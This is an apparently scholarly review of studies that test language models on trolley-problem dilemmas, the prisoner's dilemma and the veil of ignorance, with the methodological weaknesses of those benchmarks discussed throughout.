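*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 75 model configurations. They range from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates. Each standard model answered 10,000 generated dilemmas, and each model that reasons at length before answering got 5,000. Takemoto calculated the nine effects for each model and measured their straight-line distance *D* from the human values.

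Larger models gave answers closer to people's. Distance fell with size *S* roughly as *D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10), so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. After allowing for size, Takemoto found no detectable effect of release date. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend would be hard to detect, and the results describe systems older than today's best.

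Takemoto's study measures resemblance to the average visitor to a website whose visitors were mostly from Western countries. Takemoto interprets the trend as an improvement in moral judgement, but acknowledges both this limit of the measure and the lack of evidence that a smaller distance means better judgement in practice.

An earlier study of 52 models gives a better idea of what the distances consist of. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, report these approximate effects for people and for two families of OpenAI models:

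| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More people over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over large people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The models mostly have the same preferences as people, but much stronger ones. The exception in the table is fitness, where they slightly favour larger people. GPT-4o also gave age less weight than people did (0.2 against 0.5). Other models differed more from people. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured passengers over pedestrians and people of low status over those of high status. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models with a different set of dilemmas and also found biases in every model. The open-source models showed stronger preferences for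 marginalised groups.

In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, the distances from people were 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4, 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the GPT-4o family, and 1.2 for Claude 3 Opus. A system that chose by coin toss would show zero for all nine effects, and its distance from the human values would be about 1.1. On this measure, GPT-4o is only slightly closer to people than random choice is, although it shares most of their preferences. The distance increases as much when a shared preference is too strong as when it is too weak.

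Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to human answers either. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a distance of 0.8, while its successor, Llama 3.1, had a distance of 1.6. Such a surprisingly large change after a minor update makes it hard to treat these distances as a measure of settled moral views.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 460 dilemmas, machine-translated into 107 languages. It presented each dilemma with the two options in both orders. To stop models from avoiding the question, it gave them the start of an answer to complete, "it should save...".

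The comparison covers six attributes. For each one, *p* is the share of cases in which a model makes a particular choice, such as saving humans over pets or more lives over fewer. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six shares and the human ones, ‖*p*ₕ − *p*ₘ‖, which ranges from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o mini scored worst, mainly because it nearly always gave the same answer on a given attribute. It saved humans over pets 100% of the time.

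GPT-4o mini always saved the humans over the pets, as most people would, so it is odd to count this as a moral failing. It scores badly because a minority of visitors to the website chose the pets, and a perfectly aligned model would have to choose them as often as the visitors did. That requirement makes sense if the aim is to simulate a population, but much less sense as a standard for a car, which would have to vary its choice of victim from one accident to the next.

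The decision rule of Noothigattu and colleagues would fail this test too. If it always sided with the majority on the six attributes, its misalignment score would be about 0.8, based on the human effects from the Moral Machine. A coin toss would do better, at about 0.5, and only three of the models scored below 0.6. These figures are rough because the human values vary between countries. But they show that the same 40 million decisions can produce two incompatible standards, one that treats the majority's choice as correct and another that requires a system to match the full spread of choices. Jin and colleagues use the human data as the "ground truth for alignment", but warn that the data do not prescribe how a system should act.

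The language of the question affected the answers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in other languages. But the model did not do systematically better in widely spoken languages. Its misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, against 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.54 in Bosnian. Jin and colleagues also found no significant link between misalignment and a language's number of speakers for most of the other models.

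### Labels, wording and the word "no"

A model's answers can reveal a moral preference only if they stay the same when the tester changes something morally irrelevant. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), the first of the language-model studies, asked four models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" and found that they broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans and larger groups. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) checked whether those answers stayed the same under morally irrelevant changes.

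Oh and Demberg first repeated the test with Llama 2 and got almost the same results. Then they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's decisions. Swapping the two labels between the scenarios also changed the preferences noticeably.

Oh and Demberg also found that the test items distributed attributes unevenly between the two labels. If Case 1 saves the women more often than Case 2 does, a model that always answers "Case 1" will appear to favour women, even if it ignores everything else in the dilemma. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, some of the apparent preferences disappeared and the models seemed to be choosing at random. The same models did well on cases without a dilemma, so they could follow the instructions and the story.

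Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements are invalid. I think they are right about the models they tested. I am less sure how much of their criticism applies to the 2026 scaling study, which uses far larger models but takes its method from the earlier work. Takemoto expects different prompts to change the numbers but not the general trend. A bias towards one label would probably not produce such a regular relationship with model size on its own, though it could if small models are more prone to it than large ones.

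Jin and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, using five paraphrases of each prompt. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases. Coin tosses would reach that level of agreement in 37.5% of cases, so the models were far from random, but in about a quarter of the dilemmas the answer depended on how the question was worded.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that wording had a more systematic effect. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set a cost-benefit calculation against a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias, which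 is a preference for doing nothing over acting.

A second, preregistered study with 490 people found the omission bias again. Cheung and colleagues phrased its questions so that "no" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The decisions of every model except GPT-4o shifted towards "no", while people's did not.

A bias toward answering no, or toward inaction, could decide the result of a trolley test. Suppose the test asks "Is it permissible to push the man?" and "Is it wrong to throw the switch?" The usual answer to both is no, so a system that always says no gets full marks. If the second question becomes "Is it permissible to throw the switch?", the same system gets it wrong. A system that always prefers inaction is right about Footbridge and wrong about Switch, whatever the wording. Testers can catch both problems by asking both whether each act is permissible and whether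 it is wrong, and counting an answer only if the two responses agree.

### Models that have read about trolleys

A language model may also have seen the answers in its training data. Models learn to predict words, and Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in that data. Philosophers, psychologists and journalists have written about the trolley problem for decades, and they usually report the same verdicts, that one should throw the switch but should not push the man.

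Switch and Footbridge are a demanding pair for a rule-based program, but they may be the easiest items available for a language model. *A moral Turing test*, a 2026 paper, reports that two old GPT-3.5 models reproduced the human pattern on dilemmas from Joshua Greene and colleagues, who found that people endorse a sacrifice less readily when they have to push someone themselves. These dilemmas have been standard in moral psychology for years, so we can't tell from the match alone whether the models distinguished the cases by their moral features or recognised them.

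Researchers have tried to get round this by using questions that a model is less likely to have read, or by generating new dilemmas. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the exact wording that human participants had seen, including items from studies still under review. Takemoto generates dilemmas by combining nine attributes in so many ways that a model is unlikely to have seen any particular one, and Jin and colleagues say that their dilemmas were not online.

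Using new items prevents a model from answering from memory, but it could still apply the general findings of the Moral Machine, which newspapers and research papers have reported. A model trained on reports that people save the young before the old could answer thousands of new dilemmas accordingly. The models do not seem to be simply copying the survey, since GPT-4o gave much less weight to age than people did and had the opposite preference on fitness, but they could still have learned the more common preferences from such reports. This is acceptable in a test of whether a model can predict human judgements, and is a problem only if the tester wants to conclude that the model worked out the answer from the facts of the case.

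Most of the altered tests change the wording but keep the moral structure. A more revealing test would keep the familiar wording and change a fact that should change the verdict. Berreby and colleagues changed such a fact when they swapped the numbers on the two tracks. A tester could give a language model the usual story with one person on the main track and five on the side track, or with a main track that ends safely before it reaches the five. If the model still recommends throwing the switch, it is probably responding to the familiar story instead of the altered one. A changed answer would at least show that the model used the new fact, though one success would not show that it does so reliably.

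### Whether driverless cars need an answer

Researchers often justify these tests by pointing to driverless cars. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019), which presents a driving simulator for collecting moral decisions, states that such vehicles will "inevitably face moral dilemmas". In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) compared the academic literature with reports from companies that build the cars. Trolley problems dominated the academic discussion of ethics, but the industry reports did not address them. The reports alluded to extreme situations in which a crash is unavoidable, but the companies relied mainly on traffic rules, collision avoidance and quick investigations.

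Self-driving cars' problems on real roads also look different from a trolley problem. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thinks the trolley problem is a poor guide to designing a car. His *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020) proposes three norms instead. A robot should never deliberately harm a person. It should be no more likely to harm someone by accident than a skilled and alert human would be. And it must learn to anticipate and avoid "Deadly Dilemmas", in which it can only choose whom to kill. A good driver who comes close to such a situation thinks back to the earlier decision that would have prevented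 it. For example, a driver should enter a narrow street slowly enough to stop if a child runs out.

On this view, the Moral Machine starts the scenario too late. By the time a visitor sees the dilemma, the brakes have failed and every choice that required skill is in the past. A more realistic simulation does not necessarily fix this. *TrolleyMod* has better graphics and physics than the website, but the car accelerates by itself, the driver can only swerve left or right, not brake, and the experimenter can add invisible barriers to make sure that the car hits someone.

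But even careful drivers have accidents, and a car needs some policy for when prevention fails. Martins Martinho Bessa found that academics and companies agree that driverless cars will not eliminate accidents. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their rule for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has given no answer. Leaving out an explicit rule does not avoid the issue, because the car will still do something.

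Kuipers has an answer to this. A car's perception is imperfect, so it can never be sure that it faces a choice between exactly two deadly outcomes. Given what its sensors show, a near miss is far more likely:

*p*(near miss | observation) ≫ *p*(deadly dilemma | observation)

The car should brake at once and steer to minimise the risk of injury. If someone dies anyway, its response was still reasonable because it never selected a victim.

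Minimising the risk of injury is itself a policy for rare cases, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. It is also a better policy than ranking victims, because the car does not have to work out in a fraction of a second who is an executive and who is homeless. But it still involves moral choices. Steering away from a group of pedestrians may put a single cyclist at slightly greater risk, or protect people on the road at some risk to the passenger, and somebody has to decide how these risks compare. The calculation can ignore age, gender, fitness and status, but it must still account for the number of people at risk and the choice between passengers and pedestrians.

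## The prisoner's dilemma as a test of cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time and each player's result depends on both choices, whereas in a trolley case one agent decides and other people bear the result. The dilemma's payoffs are given as numbers, so a program can process it with much less hand-written encoding. Game theorists have also proved that a self-interested player should defect, and no comparable proof exists for the trolley problem. However, many moral theories recommend cooperating, which creates a problem for anyone using the dilemma as a test.

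### The game and the proof

In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells. If both stay silent, they get short sentences on a minor charge. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, each gets a sentence in between. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

Game theorists replace the sentences with four payoffs: the temptation *T* for defecting against a cooperator, the reward *R* for mutual cooperation, the punishment *P* for mutual defection, and the "sucker" payoff *S* for cooperating with a defector. Any game with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* is a prisoner's dilemma. The most common numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give these results (your payoff first):

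| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the dominant choice in the prisoner's dilemma because it is better whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so both defect and get 1, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

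In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry (1997, revised 2025) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would settle on a Nash equilibrium; the game wasn't designed as a test of ethics. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing only their own move, and mutual defection is the only such outcome in this game.

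This makes the dilemma an odd benchmark for ethical systems. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that a prisoner who follows the golden rule stays silent, as does one who follows Kant's rule of acting only on principles that everyone could adopt. A utilitarian would seem to stay silent too, since that minimises the total time in prison. A tester could therefore write two opposite answer keys, and a program that defects would pass a test of self-interested reasoning but fail most tests of morality.

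### Giving weight to the other player's payoff

The simplest way to make a calculating program cooperate is to change what it maximises. Suppose it values each outcome at its own payoff plus *a* times the other player's payoff. A selfish program has *a* = 0, and a utilitarian one, which weights both payoffs equally, has *a* = 1.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
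| Program defects | 5 | 1 + *a* |

Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if 3 + 3*a* ≥ 5, which requires *a* to be at least 2/3. Cooperating with a defector is at least as good as defecting if 5*a* ≥ 1 + *a*, which requires *a* to be at least 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant once *a* reaches 2/3, although at exactly 2/3 the two moves tie against a cooperator.

A moderate concern for others, between 1/4 and 2/3, strangely makes the program defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors.

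Even the utilitarian result depends on the numbers. If *T* is 10 instead of 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one-sided defection produces a total of 10 points, against 6 for mutual cooperation. A utilitarian program facing a cooperator should then defect, so a program that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma is not carrying out utilitarianism correctly. Some authors rule out such games by also requiring *R* to be at least the average of *T* and *S*, but the basic definition allows them.

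Tilley's *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* points out that altruists can still face a prisoner's dilemma, though it describes one special kind of altruism that prevents this. The dilemma remains, for example, if *P* rises from 1 to 2 and both players have *a* = 1/2. The four outcomes are then worth 5, 4.5, 3 and 2.5 to them, in the same order as before, so both still do better by defecting.

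The economist Ken Binmore objects to changing the payoffs. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he treats payoffs as a record of the players' preferences, as revealed by their choices. Anything a player cares about, including the other player's welfare, should already be included in them. Someone who adds a weight afterwards is solving a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences similarly argues that the prison story doesn't really have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma for someone with an impulse towards altruism, honour or fairness.

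Binmore is right about the logic, since the game is no longer a dilemma when *a* is above 2/3. But the payoffs in a machine test are usually points, money or years in prison, which are not yet anyone's overall preferences. A designer has to decide how the program should turn these payoffs into a choice, and the weight *a*, another free parameter, is one way to do that. The objection does show that a program with a high weight has not overcome a conflict between self-interest and the common good, because its designer removed the conflict before the game began.

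### Playing the game again

Cooperation can also pay for a selfish player if the game continues. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ*, called the discount factor, that the players will meet for another. Take the strategy known as Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. Someone who always cooperates with it can expect

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

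Someone who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which means *δ* ≥ 1/2. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so if *δ* is below 1/2, no threat can sustain steady cooperation between selfish players. The mathematician John Nash had already described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment and seen that it could be an equilibrium.

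Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of *δ*. If both players know which round is the last, the argument for cooperating fails. Neither can be punished after the final round, so both defect in it. Because they will defect in the final round whatever happens, neither can be punished for defecting in the round before, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

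The best-known repeated games are the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Researchers submitted programs, and each program played all the others. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. It never outscores its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has, but it won on total points by getting long runs of cooperation from many different programs. Its success depended on which other programs had entered, as later tournaments with language models confirm.

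### Changing how the player reasons

The philosopher David Gauthier, a contractualist who tried to derive morality from self-interest, took a third approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He kept the payoffs and the single round, but disputed the step from "defecting is dominant" to "a rational player defects". His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate too, and defects against everyone else. A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the dominant option. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because two constrained maximisers get 3 each when they play each other, while two straightforward maximisers get only 1 each.

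This works only if people can tell the two types apart. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained maximiser is fooled into cooperating with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect. Compared with the 1 point from mutual defection, a constrained maximiser gains 2 from mutual cooperation and loses 1 by being fooled, while a straightforward maximiser gains 4 by fooling someone. The constrained maximiser does better on average if 2*p* − *q* > 4*q*, so *p* must be more than two and a half times *q*.

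Gauthier thought that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on. Critics reply that a player may gain from being disposed to cooperate, but gains more by dropping that disposition once the other player is about to cooperate. A program is a clearer case than a person, because its designer can choose the disposition in advance and the program cannot drop it later.

Suppose the other player is your exact copy and will reason exactly as you do. Either you both cooperate and get 3 each, or you both defect and get 1 each, which seems to favour cooperating. But your choice does not cause your copy's choice, and whatever the copy does, you get more by defecting. Decision theorists disagree about which argument is correct. Unlike people, software can meet an exact copy of itself, though two copies of a language model usually do not reason exactly alike because the model picks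 its words partly at random.

Economists have a less extreme version of the same idea. A player they call *homo moralis* gives some weight to what would happen if the other player acted the same way. If that weight is *κ*, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, so cooperating is at least as good once *κ* reaches 1/2. Against a defector, 1/3 is enough. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the calculated choices of a purely selfish player and a *homo moralis* in a version of the game where one player moves first.

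Programs can also read each other's code before they play. A program might cooperate only if the other program's text is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can improve their expected payoff by replacing their code after seeing the other's.

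A program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A theorem in logic implies that two such programs will find the proofs they need, even if their code differs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote programs for these games that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code.

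### What language models choose

In most tests of language models, researchers write a prompt in which they explain the payoffs in words, list the earlier rounds and ask for the next move. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 and told five models that there would be ten rounds. The models played against each other and against some simple strategies, including one that defects in the first round and then always cooperates.

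GPT-4 started by cooperating, but after the other player defected once, it defected in every remaining round. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference. When the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the start. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

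Akata and colleagues measured a model's performance by dividing its score by the best score it could have achieved. GPT-4 did well on this measure, scoring 0.87 in games of this type. But the researchers also call it selfish and unforgiving for the same moves, and say that there is "still substantial ground to cover" before such models are truly social.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models into tournaments like Axelrod's. Most tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The players all played each other over five phases, and strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the probability that a match would end after each round and an instruction to the models to maximise their total score.

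| Chance of ending after each round | *δ* | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The threshold of 1/2 falls between the last two rows. Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating once threats could no longer sustain cooperation, while OpenAI's model cooperated more than ever. By the end of the last tournament, the 24 players were 16 copies of Gemini and eight of a Tit for Tat variant that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini and ordinary Tit for Tat had died out.

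Gemini, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as "ruthless", did what the prompt asked. GPT-4o mini would have scored 96% on a benchmark that rewards cooperation, even though it did not follow the prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros present evidence that suggests a difference in playing style, but they ran each condition only once, and a small early advantage can grow from phase to phase.

### Adding a moral story

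The prompts in these experiments contained little or nothing of moral importance. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) added moral considerations in a simulation called MoralSim. In one story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival companies can train their models on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, rival manufacturers can make a cleaning product by a cheaper but polluting method. The simulation also included a neutral version without a moral story.

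Nine models played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pool. Their opponents either always cooperated or always defected, and in some runs a model that earned too little was eliminated. The prompts did not set the models an explicit goal. The "morality score" is the percentage of rounds in which a model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share that it contributed. These are the results for five of the models:

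| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when there was a moral reason to, so the low scores in the neutral version do not show that a model is indifferent to morality. The models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when they risked elimination.

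The morality score uses a questionable standard. To get 100, a model must keep cooperating with an opponent who defects every time. Tit for Tat would score only a little over 50, because half of the opponents always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8 and matched its opponents' previous moves more closely than any other model, so its middling score may reflect reciprocity more than weak morals. Backmann and colleagues ask whether a partner's breach of contract justifies breaching it in return, but the score treats every breach as unjustified.

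### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The main prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The options were labelled with neutral letters, which changed from trial to trial to guard against a bias towards one label.

The models played coordination and competition games similarly but differed widely in how often they cooperated, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments. Rates also changed between versions of the same company's models. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the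 time. Newer models have since replaced these, and the rates varied too much between versions to safely guess how the newer models would play.

The extremes are not quite comparable, since the smaller models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while the frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per pairing. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more often if its opponents do.

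Models with similar overall cooperation rates can also behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the last round. An even simpler explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to Tit for Tat, since it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. A program with no values that only copies its opponent's last move would also cooperate in the final round with anyone who cooperated in the ninth.

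A more recent comparison, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that many models don't respond as people do to playing repeatedly with the same partner. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 28.5% when their partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi showed the opposite pattern to people, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones.

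### Training a model to cooperate

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used the game to instil moral rules as well as to test for them. They took Gemma 2, a small model from Google with about two billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded moves more likely. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, the main opponent was Tit for Tat, and the prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2". Different copies of the model received different rewards:

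- Selfish: the model's own points.
- Deontological: a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and nothing otherwise.
- Utilitarian: both players' points added together, which corresponds to *a* = 1.
- Combined: the model's own points, with the deontological penalty.

The selfish model learned to defect. This was short-sighted, because against Tit for Tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns only 1. The deontological model almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators, and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. Moral rewards also partly reversed earlier selfish training. The prompt asked which action would achieve "the highest possible score", so the moral training taught the models not to take the question literally.

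Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other games. The deontological model mostly kept to its rule, but the utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the highest joint total requires defection. It had learned to cooperate, as a utilitarian would in the prisoner's dilemma, but not to add up the points. A test on the original game alone could not have revealed this, because a true utilitarian and an automatic cooperator make the same choices in that game.

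The labels raise a further doubt, because in the main transfer test cooperation was "action3" and defection "action4", so cooperating still had the lower number. When the researchers instead swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the models' behaviour changed. *MoralReason* (2025) argues more broadly that the training and test games are too similar to show that the moral lesson generalises.

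The later paper *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on purely numerical games cut a model's harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. But this worked only with repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, a type that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not carry over to those settings.

### What a cooperation rate leaves out

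A cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a system chose the move labelled "cooperate". It depends on the opponents, on whether the game will continue, on what the prompt asks for, and on the payoffs. The payoffs matter more than they may seem to. These are the weights *a* that a player would need in order to cooperate in a single round, given the numbers in four of the studies:

| Study | *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
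|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros; Affonso | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Tennant and colleagues | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Akata and colleagues | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

A player who always gives the other player's payoff half the weight of their own would cooperate with everyone under Tennant and colleagues' payoffs. Under Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the same player would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and under the standard payoffs they would do the reverse. Two studies can therefore find different cooperation rates even when their players have the same values.

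The rate also doesn't measure effects on people outside the game. In the original story, the two players may be guilty of robbery, and they cooperate by staying silent, which keeps the truth from the court. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the same sense, at their customers' expense. Affonso cites research in which pricing programs learned to collude like this without being told to. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each shop 3 points but takes 5 from customers. The total is then 1, compared with 2 if both shops defect and customers lose nothing. A utilitarian who counts everybody would want the shops to defect.

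In MoralSim, cooperation helps people outside the game, but the payoffs don't include them. In the privacy story, the two companies split the users evenly if both respect privacy, and 75 to 25 if only one does. The companies' combined profit is the same either way, so a utilitarian would have reason to object to a single violation only if they also counted the users, who are not players. Most models scored lowest in this story and highest in the contract story, where the only victim is the other player. Backmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the players are partners in the contract story and rivals in the other two. To separate the effect of that relationship from the effect of harm to outsiders, a tester could keep the payoffs and the relationship fixed and change only whether cooperation helps or harms people outside the game. A system that cooperates equally often in both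 versions is ignoring those people, even if its score is high.

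## The veil of ignorance as a procedure and as a test

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player knows which player they are. Suppose instead that two people must agree on how to play before they learn which player they will be. With the usual payoffs, they can choose 3 each, 1 each, or 5 for one player and 0 for the other. They have good reason to choose 3 each, which has both the highest minimum payoff and the highest average. But if the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 10, the unequal outcome averages 5. A cautious person still wants 3 each, while someone who goes by averages prefers the unequal outcome.

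The veil of ignorance extends this idea from two positions to a whole society, and theorists disagree in the same way about how a person behind it should choose. A tester therefore has to adopt one of their views before scoring a machine's answer.

### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for the basic structure of their society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (Paulo and Pölzler, 2020) lists the conditions he placed on this "original position". The parties represent free and equal persons. They are rational and self-interested but not envious, and they are willing to comply with whatever justice demands.

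A "thin" veil hides facts about the parties themselves, such as their age, race, wealth, health and religion. Rawls's own "thick" veil also hides basic facts about their society, including its wealth and the makeup of its population. The parties still know general facts about human needs, psychology and economics.

The parties behind the veil produce principles, which other people then have to apply to cases. Paulo and Pölzler therefore distinguish the veil from thought experiments like the trolley problem, which philosophers developed to support or illustrate specific claims. The veil is a method for reaching an impartial standpoint, and people can use it to argue about almost anything. The political theorist Joseph Carens used it to argue about migration by hiding from the parties which country they were born in. Bioethicists have disagreed about whether people behind the veil would want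 hospitals to allocate treatment by how many healthy years it adds.

In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben denies that the original position is a thought experiment and notes that Rawls did not call it one in his original book. Rawls did use the term later, alongside "device of representation". Leben compares the original position to Leonhard Euler's treatment of the bridges of Königsberg. The townspeople had tried for years to find a walk that crossed each of their seven bridges exactly once. Euler ignored the streets and distances, counted how many bridges met at each piece of land, and proved that no such walk exists. On Leben's reading, Rawls similarly stripped away everything that sets people's interests against each other, then derived the rule that solves the problem of cooperation.

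Nearly twenty years before Rawls's book, the economist John Harsanyi described a similar choice but derived a different rule. His result casts doubt on the comparison between the veil and a derivation. If the comparison held, the veil would be an excellent benchmark, because a derivation has a correct result.

### Where Rawls and Harsanyi part

Harsanyi assumed that someone who does not know which of *n* people they will be should give each possibility a probability of 1/*n*. A rational person maximises expected utility, which in this case is

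(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*.

This is simply the average utility of everyone in the society. A selfish person behind Harsanyi's veil therefore chooses as a utilitarian would.

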